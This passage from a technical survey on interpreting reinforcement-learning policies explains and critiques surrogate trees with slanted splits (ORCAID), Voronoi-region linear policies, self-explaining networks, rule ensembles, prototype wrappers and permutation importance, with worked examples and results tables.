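On a plot of gap against speed, this border is a slanted line. A tree that tests the two inputs separately has to approximate the line with a staircase, and needs 15 steps to stay within 1.5 metres of it for speeds up to 30 metres per second. A slanted, or oblique, split compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, so it needs only one test: gap − 1.5 × speed < 0.

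This weighted sum is easy to read because it has a familiar meaning. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) makes a similar case for bridge maintenance, where a weighted sum of the inputs resembles a bridge's health index and the split resembles a trigger for repairs. Designers who know the physics can also supply the sum as an input. Al-Tamari and Kadour gave their tree the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity as an extra input, so a split on that input alone is a slanted border in the original inputs.

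Slanted splits can also be simplified during training so that each tests a single input. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes trees that serve as the policy from the start of training. Each split has a weight for every input but uses only the largest. For example, 2x₁ + x₂ > 1 becomes 2x₁ > 1, or x₁ > 0.5. A state with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9 passes the slanted test but fails the simplified one. The rest of the tree can adapt to such changes during training, whereas simplifying the splits of a finished surrogate would just make it less accurate.

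### How ORCAID finds its regions

ORCAID, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, fits slanted borders and linear formulas to an already trained network. It groups the states the policy has visited, samples new states around the centre of each group, and records the network's actions there. It picks each centre equally often, so places where the policy spends most of its time don't dominate the data. For Pendulum, a task in which a motor swings a pole upright, ORCAID sorted 20,000 recorded steps into 15 groups and sampled 5,000 new states around their centres.

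It then grows a tree. A split with weights w and threshold b sends a state x to the left if w·x ≤ b and to the right otherwise. To judge a split, ORCAID fits a separate linear formula to each side and calculates

ℓ(w,b) = (N_L/N) × MSE_L + (N_R/N) × MSE_R,

where N_L and N_R are the numbers of states on the left and right, N is their total, and each MSE is the mean squared error of that side's formula. If the policy has several controls, ORCAID averages the error over them.

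For the cart, with x spread evenly from −1 to 1, some possible first splits score as follows:

| First split | Error ℓ |
|---|---|
| none (one formula) | 0.036 |
| x ≤ 0.5 | 0.025 |
| x ≤ 0 | 0.021 |

The best first split is at 0, where the policy doesn't change. The next two splits, at −0.5 and 0.5, remove all the remaining error, but the tree then has four leaves, two of which have the same formula, −2x. A reader might think that the policy changes at 0.

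ORCAID's merging step deals with such leftovers by joining neighbouring leaves if a single formula fits both nearly as well. It then shortens the conditions with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm. For the cart, this gives the three regions in the first table.

With many inputs, ORCAID can't try every slanted split, so it searches in stages:

1. It compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions, draws many random borders through sampled states, and keeps the one with the lowest error.
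2. If that error is still too high, it improves the border with differential evolution, a search that repeatedly mixes candidate solutions and keeps the better ones.
3. In each leaf, it drops inputs from the formula if their coefficients are close to zero or if removing them barely raises the error.

Finally, ORCAID gathers more data, as DAgger does, but only around states where the surrogate's action is far from the network's. It stops when the return no longer improves.

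A leaf stops splitting when its error falls below a chosen tolerance, so a loose tolerance can hide places where the policy changes. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.05 for MountainCar, where the force also runs from −1 to 1. With that tolerance, ORCAID would accept one formula for the whole cart policy, a = −1.375x, because its error is 0.036. The reader would not learn that the push levels off at a drift of 0.5, where this formula is wrong by 0.31.

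For MountainCar, the method produced two rules. The position x and velocity v are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The force is 0.8x + 0.4 if any of three slanted conditions holds, and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 otherwise. The first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the policy pushes right when one of the conditions holds and left when none does. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that the two rules perform as well as the network.

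### Results on nine tasks

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with three other surrogates. Cubist produces rules whose conditions each test a single input, and each rule has its own linear formula. The decision trees split on one input at a time and output a constant at each leaf. RuleFit fits one linear formula to the whole task, and each of its rules adds a fixed amount to the action when its conditions hold. All of them used repeated data gathering.

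Each cell below gives the surrogate's return as a percentage of the network's, its mean squared error on test states (in thousandths), and its size, which is roughly the number of coefficients and conditions. The errors are comparable only within a row because the tasks' actions have different ranges.

| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | Decision tree | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 98 / 17 / 24 | 97 / 22 / 49 | 99 / 20 / 185 | 82 / 36 / 61 |
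| Pendulum | 92 / 24 / 59 | 95 / 21 / 250 | 93 / 37 / 1,625 | 60 / 104 / 43 |
| LunarLander | 90 / 71 / 316 | 88 / 64 / 1,161 | 39 / 102 / 4,099 | 79 / 100 / 137 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84 / 15 / 19 | 82 / 8 / 27 | 85 / 7 / 848 | 78 / 13 / 61 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103 / 12 / 146 | 69 / 12 / 1,595 | 5 / 42 / 4,147 | 7 / 43 / 94 |
| Reacher | 80 / 3 / 457 | 81 / 2 / 4,820 | 56 / 7 / 3,328 | 42 / 8 / 212 |
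| Swimmer | 90 / 59 / 62 | 101 / 36 / 2,761 | 95 / 58 / 2,384 | 87 / 65 / 109 |
| Hopper | 89 / 51 / 720 | 86 / 46 / 850 | 17 / 56 / 4,238 | 85 / 77 / 287 |
| Half Cheetah | 78 / 51 / 3,215 | 85 / 42 / 7,500 | 47 / 72 / 6,032 | 46 / 81 / 721 |

Cubist imitated the network more closely than ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks, but ORCAID's models were smaller on all nine, partly because Cubist builds a separate set of rules for each control. MountainCar and the three pendulum tasks have only one control, so they give a fairer comparison of slanted and single-input conditions. On these four tasks, Cubist's models were still 1.4 to 11 times as large as ORCAID's. On Inverted Double Pendulum, the two had the same error but very different returns, 103% and 69%, probably because small deviations quickly topple the poles.

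The sizes of the decision trees are inflated. On MountainCar, a tree with one threshold and two constant forces has a counted size of 6, although three numbers are enough to write it down. The count adds the depth and the number of inputs for every leaf, so it inflates deep trees most. Even with a less inflated count, Pendulum's tree would be at least four times as large as ORCAID's model.

In tests that removed one component at a time, replacing the linear formulas in the leaves with constants lowered the return on Pendulum from 92% to 78% at the same depth. Without repeated data gathering, the return on Swimmer fell from 90% to 72%. Merging reduced the size of the Swimmer model from 78 to 62 and hardly affected its return.

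ORCAID's models are short only for the simpler tasks. Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 inputs and six controls, needed 3,215 parameters to reach 78% of the network's return (or 84% in another table in the paper). It was the largest task Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried, and they expect that larger tasks may require reducing the inputs first. The method also assumes a deterministic policy, and it can't correct its drift without access to the network.

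### Nearest reference points

Regions can be defined by reference points instead of fitted borders. In a Voronoi partition, each state belongs to the region whose reference point is nearest. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) divides up a policy this way, with a linear formula in each region.

The method starts with a single region and repeatedly runs the network, training each region's formula on the states that fall in that region. It periodically replays the latest run and tracks the formula's average error since the run entered the current region. If that error exceeds a limit and the current state is far enough from the region's reference point, the state becomes a new reference point. The method also periodically compares neighbouring formulas and deletes one if their coefficients are nearly the same.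 In the last stage of training, it keeps the regions fixed and improves only the formulas.

On MountainCar, the surrogates earned an average return of 93.5, the same as the network, and the best one had 32 regions. ORCAID needed only two rules for this task, though for a different network. On SimpleGoal, where an agent crosses a square to reach a corner and must avoid a pit in the middle, the surrogates' average return was 12.7, compared with the network's 16.6. The best surrogate had 13 regions and failed to avoid the pit from some states.

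The borders in such a partition lie midway between neighboring reference points. For the cart, reference points at −1, 0 and 1 put the borders at −0.5 and 0.5, where the policy changes. Points at −0.8, 0 and 0.8 would put them at −0.4 and 0.4, and the outer formulas would then have to fit a bend in the policy. The method adds a point wherever the error passes the limit, so nothing ensures that the borders fall where the policy changes.

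*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) changes how the method chooses new points by using the critic, a second network that estimates action values during training. The imitation error determines which regions to split first. Within a region, the method takes the states far from the reference point and rates the surrogate's action in each with Q(s, π̂(s)). It then groups the lowest-rated 50% to 80% of these states, depending on the task, and makes the group centres new reference points.

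The aim is to add detail where the surrogate's actions are bad, but a low rating can also mean that the state itself is bad. Suppose the network and the surrogate choose the same action in one state, worth 30, while in another state the network's action is worth 60 and the surrogate's is worth 40. The method would add a region for the first state before the second, although the surrogate loses nothing in the first and 20 in the second. Ranking states by Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π̂(s)) would avoid this.

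Deproost and colleagues compared the critic's choices with random ones, averaging over 20 runs:

| Task | Network's return | Return, critic | Return, random | Regions, critic | Regions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

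The critic's version had far fewer regions, with a slightly lower return on MountainCar and LunarLander. But because the numbers of regions differ so much, these results don't show how well random placement would do with equally few. The clearest evidence for the critic comes from BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, where the critic's version got a higher return with a third of the regions.

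### What each border tells a reader about when

Suppose the car that keeps a distance of 1.5 seconds is travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind another car. The slanted rule shows that it brakes because the gap is less than the 37.5 metres it covers in 1.5 seconds. The rule also shows that the car would stop braking if the gap grew to 37.5 metres or its speed fell to 20 metres per second. The matching step of the staircase, "speed from 24 to 26 and gap below 37.5," is even easier to check, but the reader has to compare several steps to see that a lower speed would also stop the braking.

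With reference points, the reader learns which typical case the state resembles. Say that point A has a gap of 20 and a speed of 20, and point B has a gap of 40 and a speed of 10. The car's state is nearer to A, so A's formula applies. In straight-line distance, a state is nearer to A whenever

gap < 22.5 + 0.5 × speed.

So the border between two reference points is also a slanted inequality, but its slope comes from the positions of the points, not from fitting the policy. The border also depends on the units. A state with a gap of 28 and a speed of 12 is nearer to A, but if speeds were in kilometres per hour, it would be nearer to B. With 32 regions, a reader may have to compare a state with 32 points to find its region. Deproost and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that such borders are hard to interpret and suggested that a future version should split along single inputs instead.

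Slanted inequalities also become hard to read as inputs are added. One of ORCAID's models for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with two joints, splits all states into two regions with this condition:

0.2 × (angle of joint 1) + 0.7 × (angle of joint 2) + 0.2 × (sideways velocity) − 0.6 × (upward velocity) + 0.2 × (angular velocity of joint 1) > 0.4.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the two largest weights to interpret this condition as meaning that the robot is folded and has little upward velocity, so it may be in its power stroke. But if the other three inputs are all near 1, their weighted sum is about 0.6, which alone exceeds the threshold. The interpretation is therefore only a rough guide to when the condition holds.

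Even a readable border may not mark the most important change in behaviour. In a 2026 example from Deproost and colleagues, three regions cover MountainCar. The reference points imply borders at positions of about −0.73 and −0.37, almost regardless of velocity, because velocity varies so little in the task's units. In the middle region, the force is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, where x is position and v is velocity. At x = −0.573, the position of the region's reference point, this force pushes a stationary car left but pushes a car right if it is already moving right faster than about 0.013. The policy therefore reverses its push within a single region, which the borders don't show.

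## Policies built to explain themselves

A surrogate is a second model, so a reader has to trust that the network changes its behaviour where the surrogate does. Self-explaining policies remove the need for that trust because the agent acts on the same weights, rules or stored examples that people read.

### Weights that change with the situation

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, describe a network that computes its output as a sum of readable terms:

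f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Each h is a concept, a quantity people can interpret, and each θ is that concept's weight. A neural network computes the weights from the input, so they can differ between situations, unlike the constant weights in linear regression. The explanation of an output is the list of concepts and weights that produced it.

Suppose a car's policy sets its acceleration using two concepts. One is spare room, h₁ = (gap − 30)/10, and the other is missing speed, h₂ = (25 − speed)/5. At gaps below 50 metres the weights are 1 and 0, at gaps above 70 metres they are 0 and 1, and in between they change steadily. At a speed of 20 metres per second, the policy does the following:

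| Gap (m) | h₁ | h₂ | θ₁ | θ₂ | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 90 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The car accelerates equally at gaps of 40 and 90 metres, but the weights show different reasons. At 40 metres it is closing up on the car ahead, and at 90 it is returning to its preferred speed. A plot of the weights against the gap would show the policy switching from one to the other between 50 and 70 metres.

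The weights don't show every change of action, though. At a gap of 30 metres, the car switches from braking to accelerating because h₁ changes sign, while the weights stay at 1 and 0. To learn when the car brakes, a reader has to find where the whole sum is below zero.

Nothing in the formula stops the weights from changing wildly between nearly identical inputs, which would make the network as opaque as any other. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty during training. When the concepts are the inputs themselves, it is

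penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖,

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each input. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times this penalty.

The car's policy would be penalised at a gap of 60 metres. The weight on spare room there is 0.5, which suggests that more room means more acceleration, but acceleration actually falls by 0.5 per unit of spare room because the weights shift as the gap grows. The weight is therefore off by 1. If the weights changed more slowly, between 40 and 80 metres, the mismatch at 60 would be only 0.5. The penalty favours gradual changes, so a large λ may make a switch too gradual when the task needs a sharp one.

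In classification tests, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the largest λ. On a set of criminal risk scores, the network reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for a logistic regression with constant weights.

Single pixels make poor concepts, so for images the network can learn its own, which people interpret by looking at the training images that activate each one most. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) found in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* that the penalty keeps the weights stable but not the concepts. They altered the pixels of a handwritten 9 so that the network still classified it as a 9, but its concepts came to resemble those of a 2. A policy whose inputs are already readable can avoid this problem by using them directly as concepts.

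### A self-explaining policy for mobile phones

In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) trained such a policy for a simulated network with three phones and three base stations. Each phone receives 13 inputs: its connection to each station, the strength of each signal, the quality of its own service, and the load and service quality at each station. Each action switches the phone's connection to one station on or off. The reward measures the quality of service.

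They trained the policy with PPO, a standard algorithm that uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. Only the network that chooses actions was self-explaining. In one version they added a constant to each action's score, hoping that it would absorb the policy's general preferences and leave cleaner weights, but it made no significant difference to the weights. The table compares both versions with an ordinary network and with the best heuristic in current use, over 15 runs:

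| Policy | Mean return | Median return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.803 ± 0.247 | 1.890 |
| Self-explaining | 1.805 ± 0.200 | 1.807 |
| Self-explaining, with constant | 1.780 ± 0.239 | 1.799 |
| Heuristic | 1.428 ± 0.219 | 1.456 |

The ordinary network had the best median but not the best mean, though Nowosadko and colleagues describe it as the best. The three networks differed little compared with the variation between runs, and all three clearly beat the heuristic. These results are for a small λ of 0.001, and returns fell as λ rose.

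### From single decisions to the whole policy

The weights explain one decision at a time. To describe the policy as a whole, Nowosadko and colleagues recorded its decisions over 18,000 steps and gave each input i a "sway score" for the chosen action a*:

sᵢ = (contribution of i to a*) − (largest contribution of i to any other action),

where a contribution is the weight times the input's value. For each action, they then sorted the decisions into two to six clusters with similar sway scores and averaged the scores within each cluster.

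They used clusters because an average can hide opposite effects. Suppose a strong signal has a weight of +1 when a phone is unconnected, making it more likely to toggle its connection to a station, and a weight of −1 when the phone is connected, making it less likely to do so. If the phone spends equal time in both situations, the average weight is 0, and the signal appears irrelevant although it affects every decision. Averaging the absolute weights would give 1, which shows that the signal matters but not that its effect reverses. Two clusters of weights, one at +1 and one at −1, would show both.

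Clusters of sway scores can still miss such a reversal. Suppose signals run from −1 (weak) to 1 (strong) and contribute nothing to other actions. A phone that connects because of a strong signal has a sway score of 1 × 1 = 1, and one that disconnects because of a weak signal has a score of −1 × −1 = 1, so clustering cannot use this input to separate the two cases. Listing each cluster's typical input values beside its scores would show readers when each reason applies.

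Sway scores also don't add up to the margin by which an action wins, because each input may have a different strongest rival. Suppose two inputs make these contributions:

| Action | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle station 1 (chosen) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Toggle station 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Toggle station 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The policy chooses the first action by a margin of 1, but both of that action's sway scores are −1. A reader could conclude that both inputs counted against it.

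The clusters in the actual test were hard to interpret. Nowosadko and colleagues found two clusters for toggling station 3. In one, the strength of station 2's signal and the number of phones at station 3 counted against the action. In the other, which they found surprising, only the signal from station 1 and the connection to it mattered much. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated clusters are and has a maximum of 1, was 0.433. Higher values of λ gave better-separated clusters, so users may have to give up some return for a clearer summary.

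To check the summary, Nowosadko and colleagues averaged the sway scores for each action and compared them with three methods that score inputs after training. The scores correlated strongly with DeepLift and InputXGradient, and at best weakly with GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. This is weaker support than it seems, because InputXGradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the output, and the training penalty pushes that gradient towards the weight θ. The sway scores and InputXGradient should therefore roughly agree by design. The comparison also used averages over the clusters, so it did not test whether the clusters were meaningful.

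Even a perfect summary of the weights would not explain why they change. In this policy, an ordinary network with three layers of 256 units computes the weights, and nobody can read from it the conditions that change them. People can only run the policy and observe where the weights differ.

### Trees trained as policies

The conditions in a decision tree are explicit. Most of the trees in earlier sections imitate a network because gradient descent, the usual training method, needs a policy whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. A small change to a tree's threshold either leaves an action unchanged or switches it to a different one.

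Differentiable trees replace each hard split with a soft one that sends a state partly down both branches. For example, the share going to the short-gap branch might be

p = 1 / (1 + e^((gap − 20)/5)).

Suppose the short-gap leaf gives braking a probability of 1 and the other leaf gives it 0.4. At a gap of 25 metres, p is 0.27, so the car brakes with probability 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.4 = 0.56. Gradient descent can adjust every number in this calculation.

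A soft tree is hard to read because every leaf affects every action, so researchers usually convert it to an ordinary tree after training, which can change the policy. With a hard threshold at 20 metres, the car would brake with a probability of only 0.4 at a gap of 25 metres. The soft tree was more likely than not to brake at gaps up to about 28 metres, so the ordinary tree would be wrong about the car's most likely action between 20 and 28 metres.

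*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) reports that differentiable trees performed at least as well as a neural network in every task tested. The paper's ordinary trees earned up to seven times the reward of a tree fitted to a fixed batch of data.

Later methods avoid the conversion, so people read the same tree that the agent learned to use. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes trees that use hard, single-input splits throughout training but treat them as if they were smooth when updating the parameters, a trick known as a straight-through estimator. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead leaves the tree non-differentiable. It calculates how the tree's outputs should change to improve the policy, shifts the target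 outputs in that direction, and fits a new tree to them with a standard algorithm.

### Rules that add up to an action value

In a rule ensemble, several rules can apply at once and their weights add up. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, use one ensemble per action to estimate action values:

Q(s,a) = β₁φ₁(s) + β₂φ₂(s) + … ,

where each φ is 1 if a rule's conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The agent picks the action with the highest sum. Because the sum estimates future reward, each weight shows how much a condition adds to or subtracts from the expected outcome.

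The agent learns the rules while it explores. It first builds an ensemble of ten rules per action by adding one rule at a time and recalculating all the weights after each addition. As new experience arrives, it removes the rule with the smallest weight, looks for a better one, and recalculates the weights. It repeats this until the error stops falling or it reaches a limit on repetitions.

Yang and colleagues compared the rules with four kinds of agent in seven environments. One was a tabular agent, which stores a separate value for every state and action. Another was DQN, which estimates these values with a neural network. The other two were PPO, the algorithm from the mobile-network test, and A2C, which both train a policy alongside value estimates. The environments included the Postman tasks, in which the agent picks up and delivers items on a grid.

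| Environment | Rules | Tabular | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −147.7 | −149.0 | −147.5 | −157.2 | −150.4 |
| Cliff walking | −13.0 | −13.0 | −13.0 | −14.6 | −101.3 |
| Taxi | −21.5 | 10.6 | 3.3 | not reported | −64.1 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Postman, 4×4 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 23.0 | −90.3 | 24.5 |
| Postman, 5×5 | 32.5 | 35.8 | 33.8 | 15.8 | −58.1 |
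| Postman, 7×7 | 28.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 2.9 | −91.6 |

The rules roughly matched the best agent in most environments. On Taxi, they did much worse than the tabular agent and DQN, and Yang and colleagues say that ten rules were too few there. More rules do not always help. On MountainCar, ten rules per action gave the highest reward, while fifty gave the highest success rate.

Each rule is easy to read, but reading one alone can mislead. In Blackjack, suppose the player holds 20 without a usable ace and the dealer shows a 10. One rule adds 0.349 to the value of sticking because the hand is at least 20. Another subtracts 0.538 from that value because the dealer's card is at least 9 and the hand is between 8 and 20. Yang and colleagues interpret the second rule as a reason to avoid sticking, but a third rule subtracts 0.769 from the value of hitting because the hand is at least 17. These three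 rules give totals of −0.189 for sticking and −0.769 for hitting, so the agent should stick. To learn when the agent changes its action, a reader has to compare the totals for both actions, including any other rules that apply.

### Acting by likeness to stored cases

Rules and weights need readable inputs, which a policy that plays from images doesn't have. Prototype policies instead compare the current state with stored examples, or prototypes. Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoX*, build such a model to explain agents that play games like Super Mario. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity between a state and a prototype is

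similarity = e^(−0.05 × distance).

A prototype at a distance of 10 thus has a similarity of 0.61, and one at a distance of 40 has 0.14. The model multiplies each similarity by a weight that links the prototype to an action, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. For example, when Mario stands in front of a pipe, the model picks the jump-right action because the state resembles stored states with a pipe, a hole and a brick worth hitting.

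A pipe and a hole look different but require the same action. Ragodos and colleagues therefore train the encoder in two stages. They first teach it to place images close together if they occur close in time and receive the same action. They then add a layer that can bring different-looking states closer together if the agent treats them alike. A penalty limits how much this layer can distort the original distances.

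The idea comes from part-based convolutional networks, which can classify a bird by comparing parts of its image, such as a red head, with parts of stored images. Capsule networks, another early candidate for self-explaining vision, use groups of neurons to represent an object and properties such as its position. Both designs can show what a network recognised, but a policy also has to link that to an action.

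Prototypes show readers examples of states in which the policy takes an action, but not where it switches to a different one. A reader who sees three states in which Mario jumps has to guess what they share and how close Mario must be to a pipe before he jumps. The reference points in the previous section had a similar drawback, but a reader could at least calculate the boundaries between actions from readable inputs, whereas the distances to prototypes depend on the encoder.

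### Finding the moments that decide a game

A self-explaining model can also explain an agent's results instead of its choices. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, fit one to recorded games, using only the states, the actions and the final rewards. The agent itself stays unchanged. The model computes a number Fₜ for each time step t, taking into account related steps and similar games, and predicts the final reward as

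y = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w_T F_T.

The weights w show which steps matter most to the outcome. They are the same for every game, so they make most sense when games unfold at a similar pace. If the decisive moment comes at step 50 in one game and step 150 in another, fixed weights cannot give both moments the right importance. Guo and colleagues address this by also looking for steps that correlate with the important ones in a given game, and they offer a version in which a small network sets the weights for each game.

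They tested the weights by replaying games with random actions during the longest unbroken run of important steps. The score is

log(share of the game replaced) − log(share of the maximum possible change in reward),

and lower is better. Replacing 5% of a game and changing the reward by the maximum scores −3.0, while replacing 5% and changing it by only 10% of the maximum scores −0.7. EDGE had the best scores on Pong and on two games between simulated humanoid robots.

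Guo and colleagues then made the agents take random actions at the 30 steps that mattered most across 2,000 won games. In 500 new games of Pong, this cut the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the best alternative method. In the two robot games, it cut the rate by 35 and 43 points, compared with 34 and 41 for the best alternatives, so EDGE's advantage there may be due to chance.

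These results support EDGE's account of when a game is won or lost, but they don't show what in the state led the agent to act as it did. In one lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. A developer would still have to find out why the agent was in the wrong place.

### Explaining a policy that is already in use

Most of these designs require training a new model, and they explain that model rather than the policy already in use. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that explanations computed afterwards may be the only option for models that are already trained.

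Training a self-explaining policy on the same task does not solve this, because two policies can get the same return in different ways. For example, one car might keep a long gap and brake gently, while another keeps a short gap and brakes hard. In the mobile-network test, the self-explaining policy and the ordinary network had nearly the same mean return, at 1.805 and 1.803. But Nowosadko and colleagues did not compare their actions, so the two may have connected phones to different stations.

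How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A company that can replace a car's old driving policy with a self-explaining one gets an explanation that applies to every future decision. But the replacement may also change how the car drives, and passengers can't learn from the new policy's weights which of its habits are new. The new policy's reasons also don't help investigators find out why the car crashed under the old policy.

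One reply is to train the self-explaining model to imitate the old policy instead of learning the task from scratch. ProtoX, by Ragodos and colleagues, does this using only recorded states and actions, and aims for fidelity to the old policy rather than good play. The model is then a surrogate, with the weaknesses described earlier. For example, it could rely only on the gap while the old policy relies on the brake lights. Its explanation would then be wrong about the old policy, even though it described the model's own decisions exactly.

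The other reply is to keep most of the old network. Kenny and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced the prototype-wrapper network, which does this. Many policies consist of an encoder, which turns the state into a list of numbers z, and a final layer that computes the action as Wz + b. The wrapper keeps the encoder and replaces the final layer with comparisons to prototypes. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) sets out the training for one such policy:

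1. Record states and the trained agent's actions in them.
2. Have a person choose typical states for each action.
3. Pass the current state and the typical states through the agent's encoder, and then through small added networks.
4. Score each action by the similarity between the two results, using weights that a person has set.
5. Adjust only the added networks, so that the actions match the agent's.

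Vamshi and Yang (2026) choose the prototypes automatically in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They train a small network to bring together encoded states that receive the same action and separate those that receive different actions, while preserving the local shape of the data. They then use the recorded state nearest to the centre of each action's group as its prototype. The table compares the original policies with two wrappers. The earlier wrapper uses prototypes chosen by people for Car Racing and Pong and by simple rules for the other tasks.

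| Task | Original policy | Earlier wrapper | Automatic prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 |
| HumanoidStandup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| LunarLander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 |

These returns show that a wrapper can perform well, but not that it acts like the original. On Pong, the automatic wrapper scored 15.0 and the original 12.1, so they probably play differently. Vamshi and Yang say that the wrapper avoids completely mimicking the original policy, and they present this as an advantage. This helps a user who wants a better player, but not someone who wants to understand the original.

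Keeping the encoder does not guarantee similar behaviour either. When Vamshi and Yang used the centres of ordinary clusters as prototypes, the return on BipedalWalker fell from about 312 to −106. When they learned the prototypes along with the task, the return was 198. Both wrappers used the same encoder, so the part that the wrapper replaces can determine whether the robot walks or falls over.

Automatic prototypes also require sorting continuous actions into a few groups. Vamshi and Yang label each state by the control with the largest absolute value, which ignores direction. Strong forward and backward pushes at a robot's knee therefore belong to the same group and share one prototype, so a reader cannot tell from the prototype when the knee changes direction.

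Prototypes may still help people notice when a policy is in a situation it can't handle. Vamshi and Yang showed 25 people prototypes from Car Racing and told another 25 only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups then judged whether the car would drive safely in 20 scenes. Their ratings were similar for the ten ordinary scenes, but the people who had seen prototypes gave lower safety ratings to the ten scenes with new roads and obstacles. The car failed in all ten of those, so anyone who distrusted every unfamiliar scene would have judged them correctly without understanding the policy.

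A wrapper also does not explain the encoder. Suppose the car brakes behind a lorry, and the wrapper's explanation is that the scene resembles a stored one with a short gap and bright brake lights. The current scene has both features too, so a reader cannot tell which one made the encoder place the two scenes close together. To find out, someone would have to change the gap and the lights separately and see whether the similarity falls.

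## Ranking the inputs that drive a policy

Researchers can find out which inputs a policy relies on by changing one input at a time and checking whether the policy's action changes. They only need to be able to run the policy on altered states, without retraining it or using a surrogate. Several methods use the resulting changes in action to score each input, then rank the inputs by score.

### Shuffling one input

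Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced along with random forests (large collections of decision trees), starts from a set of recorded states and actions. Researchers shuffle the values of one input among the states, leave all the other inputs alone, and run the policy on the altered states. The importance of input j is the agreement this loses:

importance(j) = (agreement before shuffling) − (average agreement over K shuffles).

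Agreement is the share of states in which the action matches the recorded one. It starts at 100% for the policy itself and, for a surrogate, at that surrogate's fidelity.

The car's old policy brakes when the gap is below 20 metres. Otherwise, it accelerates if its speed is below 25 and holds if not. Suppose the gap is short in 30% of the visited states, the speed is high in 20%, and the two are independent. Shuffling the gap changes the action whenever the gap switches between short and long, which happens in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of states. Shuffling the speed matters only when the gap is long, so it changes the action in 0.7 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 22% of states. The gap therefore ranks above the speed. On an empty road, where the gap is never short, its importance would be zero, so the ranking depends on where the car drives as well as on its policy.

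Shuffling can separate inputs that usually occur together. In an earlier example, bright brake lights always came with short gaps, so a rule about either one predicted the braking. If the network relies only on the gap, shuffling the lights changes nothing. But shuffling also creates combinations the network never encountered, such as a short gap behind unlit brake lights, and these can inflate the importance scores. Suppose the car brakes when the lights are bright or the gap is short. Shuffling either input makes it brake in an additional 21% of states, so each gets an importance of 21 points, although on real roads the car needs only one of the two. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* reports that the method overestimates the importance of correlated inputs, and proposes a different way of shuffling.

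A surrogate can also pick up patterns that arose by chance. Random forests, for example, favour categorical inputs with many categories. Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, correct for this by shuffling the labels, which for a policy are the recorded actions. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* describes the procedure:

1. Shuffle the actions among the states. This breaks any link between inputs and actions but leaves the relations among the inputs intact.
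2. Fit a new model and record the importance of each input.
3. Repeat this several times and fit a distribution, such as a normal curve, to each input's chance importances.
4. Calculate the probability that chance alone would give a larger importance than the original one.

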